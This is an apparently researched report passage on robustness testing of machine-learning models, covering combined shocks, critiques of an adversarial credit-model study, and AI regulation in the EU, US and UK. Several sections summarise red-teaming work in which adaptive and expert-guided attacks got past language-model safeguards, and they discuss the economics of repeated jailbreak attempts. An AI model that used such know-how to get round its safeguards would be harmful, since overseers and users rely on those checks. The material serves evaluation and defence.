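A system may withstand two shocks separately but fail when they occur together. In this invented example, the hospital tests its model with frozen sensors and with an influx of unfamiliar patients. The figures are AUCs, and the pass mark is 0.80.

| | Usual patients | Unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors working | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 10% of readings frozen | 0.86 | 0.76 |

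The shocks lower performance by 0.02 and 0.03 on their own but by 0.12 together. By testing them separately first, the hospital can see that most of the damage comes from the combination.

Nobody can test every combination of shocks, since ten shocks at three levels each already make 405 different pairs. A panellist at the workshop Goel describes also warned that slow testing can lead staff to bypass the department that checks models. It therefore makes sense to start with shocks that have a common cause. For example, a heatwave brings in more elderly patients and may also overheat the equipment. Attackers can also make shocks coincide by waiting for a crisis.

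*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tested whether attacks on credit models do more harm in volatile markets. Baviskar grouped Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. Loans counted as calm if the VIX was below 15 and as stressed if it was above 20, and the study left out those in between. Baviskar trained a separate model on each group and tested it on 2,000 loans. The attack changed each input by up to 0.1, in ten steps, in the direction that most increased the model's error.

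| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 166,027 | 100,976 |
| AUC before attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC after attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy before attack | 99.85% | 99.70% |
| Accuracy after attack | 59.40% | 61.55% |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $334 | $320 |

AUC fell by 0.0877 for stressed loans and 0.0446 for calm ones, a ratio of 1.97. This is the basis for the claim that stress nearly doubles the harm. But accuracy and expected loss both worsened slightly more in calm markets, so the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. (Expected loss here comes from the model's own risk scores, so it isn't money that a lender would actually have lost.)

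A more basic problem is the AUC of 1.0000, which means that the models ranked every defaulter in the test as riskier than every borrower who repaid. Real credit models don't do that. Baviskar describes the sampled features as highly separable. A likely reason is that the data included something known only after the loan ended, such as the amount recovered from the borrower. Some of the other results can't be right as described. The study reports that a lender flagging the riskiest 10% of loans in the calm test set missed 2.9% of defaulters, but 17.4% of those loans defaulted, so the lender must have missed more than 42% of defaulters.

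Each group also had its own model, and the stressed group's model was trained on fewer loans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the market. There was no recession in 2014 or 2015, so the results show little about a real crisis. Testing attacks under different market conditions is still a good idea, but a stronger study would train one model on earlier loans, exclude information recorded after the lending decision, and attack that model in both markets.

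### What a run without failures supports

If a system has no failures in 300 random trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A system with a failure rate p passes all 300 independent trials with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. For other numbers of trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The last column of the table shows what an attacker could do if the true rate were at this limit.

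| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be up to | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The limit applies only to trials drawn the same way as those in the test. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions are not 300 independent trials. A low failure rate is also less reassuring about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker can reuse whatever worked once.

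Attackers don't choose their methods at random either. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of four leading language models with 1,000 random combinations of known tricks and 500 guided by experts. Two models failed, and for those two the experts found roughly ten times as many working combinations as the random search. But the random search had already shown where each model was weak, so random trials may rank systems correctly even when they badly underestimate the danger.

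Timm and colleagues also measured severity in dollars, as the average cost of finding one reliable way past the safeguards. For the two models that never failed, they could give only a lower bound. For example, if 1,000 random attempts cost $2 each and all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, so a random searcher would have to spend at least about $670 per success. A skilled attacker might spend much less.

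The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the rest of the system. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises research that treats failed attempts as free, because even a few hundred suspicious queries can alert a defender. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account blocked. The attacker then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account. But an attacker who can buy new accounts for ten cents each needs about six on average, for a total of 60 cents. Blocking accounts protects the system much more if they are difficult to replace.

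### Defences that passed and later failed

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The tester finds out how the defence works, looks for what it relies on, and changes the attack until it gets through or the budget runs out. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows the design, because designs tend to leak. This principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

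Many published defences passed fixed tests and then failed adaptive ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading conference had accepted that year, and got round seven. Many of them had only made it hard for standard attacks to calculate how to change an image, and images that fooled the model still existed. Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round 13 more defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

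Automated attacks have since improved. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used computer searches that adapted to each defence and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human contestants beat the defences in every scenario they tried.

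The same thing happens in privacy research, where an attacker tries to work out which data a model learned from. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), one defence cut the attack's AUC to 0.548, close to random guessing, but adapted attacks brought it back to 0.653–0.694.

These defences may still have been useful, since one that fails after a week of expert work may stop most real attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves ample computing power and deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. Their results do show that success against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of success against a determined person. The same limit applies to the two models that never failed in Timm and colleagues' test, which excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their standard "does not guarantee a secure model".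 A certified bound, such as the bank's voting guarantee, covers attacks nobody has tried, but only up to a stated size.

### Is a hardened model worth the cost?

A failed adaptive test doesn't automatically mean that the developer should harden the model. By the break-even rule of Raff and colleagues, a hardened model must give up less accuracy than it saves by stopping attacks. They add that training it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If an error costs c and hardening adds D to the cost of each decision, hardening pays only when

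c × (A × p − z) > D

As before, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy given up. With A = 95%, p = 1% and z = 0.5 points, the hardened model makes 4,500 fewer errors per million decisions. If hardening costs an extra $90,000, it is worthwhile over those million decisions only if each error costs more than $20. This estimate overstates the benefit of hardening, because hardened models resist attacks but are not immune to them.

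Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper controls, such as signing the training data cryptographically so that staff notice tampering, and limiting how often one customer can query the model. A model that outsiders never use may need no hardening. They make an exception where attacks are realistic and costly. For example, an honest borrower who defaults may still repay something, but a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that won't help recover it.

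One reply is that p, the share of inputs that are attacks, can change. If hardening lowers accuracy by three points, it breaks even when about 3.2% of inputs are attacks. A lender that sees 0.5% today would decide against it, but if somebody shares a trick that works, the rate could pass 3.2% before the lender can retrain. The lender should do the calculation with the rate it would face after a successful attack. Another reply is that the cheaper controls can fail as well. Query limits don't protect a model that attackers can download, and reviewers may stop reading carefully when most alerts are false. A company's calculation may also leave out harm to other people. For safeguards meant to stop a chatbot helping with weapons, the harm from a single successful attack could outweigh any saving.

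Raff and colleagues' advice is convincing for an ordinary company whose errors are small and reversible, as long as the company runs the adaptive test on the whole system with the cheaper controls turned on.

### Which parts of a test to keep secret

A developer can also pass by preparing for the test, even without intending to cheat. Participants at the workshop Goel describes discussed Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and wanted benchmarks to change over time. Stammel and colleagues point out that testers often use the same distortions, such as changes in brightness, that developers add to training images, which makes the models look more robust than they are.

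Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A version with a true failure rate of 1% completes 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. If a supplier tests ten such versions on 300 fresh trials each, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. A buyer should ask how many versions the supplier tested, and run new trials on the one the supplier chose.

When testing for accidental faults, testers can avoid most of the Federal Reserve's dilemma over disclosure by withholding only the altered records and a few scenarios. When testing for attacks, they also need to withhold attack methods that still work. Timm and colleagues published their scores and general method but removed details that could help an attacker. They gave the full report to the AI companies before publication and offer it to governments and established security researchers on request.

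Keeping a test secret is different from relying on a secret defence. The people who run an adaptive test should know how the defence works, even if the public doesn't. Otherwise the developer will learn only how well the defence holds up while its design stays secret. Testers also need to replace hidden scenarios once suppliers know about them. If a supplier learns that its model failed because a sensor drifted slowly, it will train against drifting sensors, so the test of the next version needs a different hidden fault.

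## What do laws and regulators require?

The European Union will soon require the developers of some AI systems to make those systems withstand faulty data and attacks. US bank regulators give advice that they don't enforce, and the Bank of England is planning tests of the financial system. None of them has set a severity level or a pass mark for shock tests of machine learning models.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

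The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that judge people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The invented bank's loan model would count as high-risk, and the hospital's risk score probably would too. A shop's recommender or a chatbot like Tay normally would not, so the Act's robustness rules don't cover many of the systems that bots and trolls attack.

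Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers may achieve this with backups, such as a nurse who takes over when a hospital's sensors freeze.

A separate rule requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to remove the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these feedback loops as a source of distribution shift, because the model's outputs change the data it later receives. If the bank's model wrongly rejects most self-employed applicants, the bank collects few new repayment records from them, so the next version is unlikely to correct the mistake.

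Systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and tampering with pretrained components. This wording covers a broker who adds false loans to the bank's records and a supplier who sells the bank a model with a backdoor.

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't specify how many frozen sensors or false records a system must withstand. It also requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring these qualities. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but developers choose the thresholds themselves. If the hospital's supplier chose a minimum AUC of 0.70 with 5% of readings frozen, a regulator who thought this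 too lax would have to argue that it was not appropriate for the ward.

The hospital should at least be able to see what the supplier chose. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, and Article 13 requires them to state the level of robustness the developer tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. A dose-response curve would be a natural way to present this information.

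### A later deadline and missing standards

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026 to systems such as the bank's, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private bank that launched its loan model in November 2027 and did not change the design would not have to comply. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

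One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements an engineer can check. A company that follows a standard can get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has met the matching legal requirement. This applies only if the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard against the Act before deciding whether to list it.

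The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A year later, only one had been published.

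EN 18286 covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for how a company governs, documents and maintains its AI systems. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have a model that fails when a few sensors freeze.

The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is further behind, but it is the closest thing so far to an official plan for testing against attacks. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their national members for comment in May 2026 and expect to publish the standard in January 2027. The draft has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing and what the tester should assume the attacker knows. It also counts tampering with the documents a system retrieves as data poisoning, so it could cover the false passages planted in the hospital assistant's document store.

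The draft says it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate, and it has a clause on acceptance criteria. But in the contents list that clause shares a page with two other kinds of test and the start of the next chapter, which leaves little room for numerical pass marks suited to loan models, medical scores and everything else the standard covers. A developer who can't reasonably use a particular technique may also use another and justify the choice in writing.

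Accidental faults have received less attention than attacks, which is surprising because they are easier to write a standard for. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's list of projects, shows that work on a separate robustness standard began on 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first deadline.

Large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different articles. Developers of the most powerful ones must carry out adversarial testing, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on how to do it. The Commission points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

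### US guidance for bank models

The US guidance on bank models covers the models that banks use in their own business, for instance to approve loans. It is separate from the Federal Reserve's annual stress test. From 2011 the main document was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

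The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30bn in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and machine learning models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a bank's credit-scoring model but not to a chatbot that advises customers or a language model that trades on the news. The regulators say they left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". They still expect a bank's general risk management to guide how it controls such systems.

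SR 11-7 recommended something close to a shock test, and the corresponding passages of SR 26-2 don't.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme inputs | Test extreme values to find where the model stops working | Not mentioned |
| Unusual conditions | Include scenarios outside the range of ordinary expectations | Monitor the model as markets, products and clients change |
| Small changes in inputs | Check that they don't cause unexpectedly large changes in outputs | Not mentioned |
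| Examples of testing | Accuracy, stability and behaviour over a range of inputs | Data held out from training, data from another period, alternative assumptions, data quality |

Testing a model on data from another period can reveal a real distribution shift, but only one that has already happened. If a bank trains its model on loans from 2015 to 2022 and tests it on loans from 2023, it won't learn how the model performs in a recession unless there was one in 2023. The extreme inputs in SR 11-7 were meant to test models under conditions missing from the data.

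SR 26-2 doesn't recommend testing extremes, but it doesn't stop a bank from doing so. It deliberately leaves the choice of tests to the bank, and says testing should be more rigorous for complex models and for those that matter most to the business. A bank could easily include injected errors in an assessment of data quality. But a testing team that wants money for such tests can no longer cite a recommendation in the guidance.

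SR 26-2 also states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking. A bank could therefore face action over losses from an untested model, but not simply for skipping the test.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for outside views on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request may lead to guidance on the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

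### The Bank of England's plans

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for AI. The committee wanted financial firms to be ready for a market shock caused by AI, and criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened.

By October the Bank was discussing such a test but had not decided to run one. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report citing unnamed sources, says that turmoil caused by AI was one of the subjects the Bank was considering for its next "system-wide exploratory scenario". This kind of exercise examines how a shock spreads between banks, investors and other firms.

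The current exercise, which is due to finish in 2027, uses a scenario of deep recession in which AI companies lose value and AI development slows. It tests the effect on investors in AI, and even a firm that uses no AI could lose money. A test of trading agents would instead have to examine how they behave when prices fall.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that AI agents have become more sophisticated and that recent incidents show how hard they are to control, individually and in groups. It adds that shared technologies and suppliers are linking financial firms more closely. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered what could happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information.

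The Bank has firmly committed to a different kind of test, a 2027 operational resilience stress test that will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It will examine how financial firms would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption that follows. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise coordinating their response to several cyber incidents at once.

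These plans partly answer the Treasury Committee's call, but a firm could do well in the 2027 test without anyone feeding false data to its models. The test checks whether payments and other services keep running when an attacker uses AI. A bank might pass because it can restore its computers quickly, even if its loan model had learned from 60 defaulted loans that a clerk had recorded as repaid.

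### Testing one model or the whole market

Testing each firm's model separately can't show what happens when many firms use the same one. Suppose ten funds each let an agent trade, and each agent has a 10% chance of acting on a false headline about a certain company by selling £200m of its shares. The price collapses if total sales exceed £1bn, which takes at least six agents.

If the agents run on unrelated models and make mistakes independently, about one false headline in 7,000 causes a collapse. If all ten use the same model and read the same feed, one in ten does. Each fund's own test gives a failure rate of 10% in both cases.

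To tell these cases apart, a regulator has to know which firms share models, suppliers and sources of news. It then has to give all their agents the same shock at the same time and let prices respond to their trades. This test also needs a different measure of failure, because an agent that sells quickly on true bad news has done its job for the fund, but ten such agents may do more damage than the news itself.

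SR 26-2 addresses a similar problem within a single bank. It advises banks to assess the risk of all their models together, including what could go wrong if several rely on the same data or assumptions. A bank can't include its competitors' models in this assessment because it can't inspect them.

### Should shock tests be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory tests is that a firm suffers only part of the harm its model's failures cause. When the invented bank wrongly rejected 144 creditworthy people from a minority, it lost the profit on 144 loans, but some of those people may have lost the chance to buy a home. The bank therefore has too little reason to look for such faults unless it is required to.

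Compulsory tests could also make results comparable. If one supplier tests its hospital model with frozen sensors and another with missing records, a buyer can't tell which model is more robust. A regulator may also need the power to compel firms to take part in tests of a whole market, because a large fund that refuses could be the one that starts a collapse by selling.

Opponents point to the cost. The EU's 2026 regulation says that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made complying with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. That is mainly an argument for finishing the standards before enforcing the rules, but tests cost money even when the rules are clear. If a set of tests costs $100,000, a supplier with 50 hospital customers pays $2,000 per hospital, while a new competitor with two pays $50,000 per hospital. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring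 fewer tests for less important uses, as SR 26-2 recommends, or by providing shared test data.

A more serious objection is that an official certificate could make buyers trust a defence that an adaptive attack would break. The EU's draft cybersecurity standard includes a warning that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". The presumption of conformity adds to the risk, because a company that has met the standard has less reason to keep looking for weaknesses.

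Attacks also change faster than standards. More than three years after the Commission's request, the standards bodies had published only one standard, and it describes no attacks. US regulators said they left generative AI out of SR 26-2 because it is changing so quickly. So the systems changing fastest get the least specific guidance, even though a few fake headlines can make some of them sell everything they hold.

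These objections apply most strongly to a fixed list of attacks with a fixed pass mark. They are weaker against compulsory tests for frozen sensors, missing values or wrong labels, because such faults don't adapt to the test. For deliberate attacks, a regulator could require an independent team to attack the system with current methods and report the resources needed to break it, without writing the methods into law.

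Regulators could also make suppliers publish their dose-response curves and let each buyer choose a limit. This would allow for differences between wards or between banks. A large hospital could use the curve to decide when nurses should take over, but a small clinic may not know how large a drop in AUC it can tolerate. Where a wrong score could lead to a patient's death, the regulator has a good case for setting a minimum standard.
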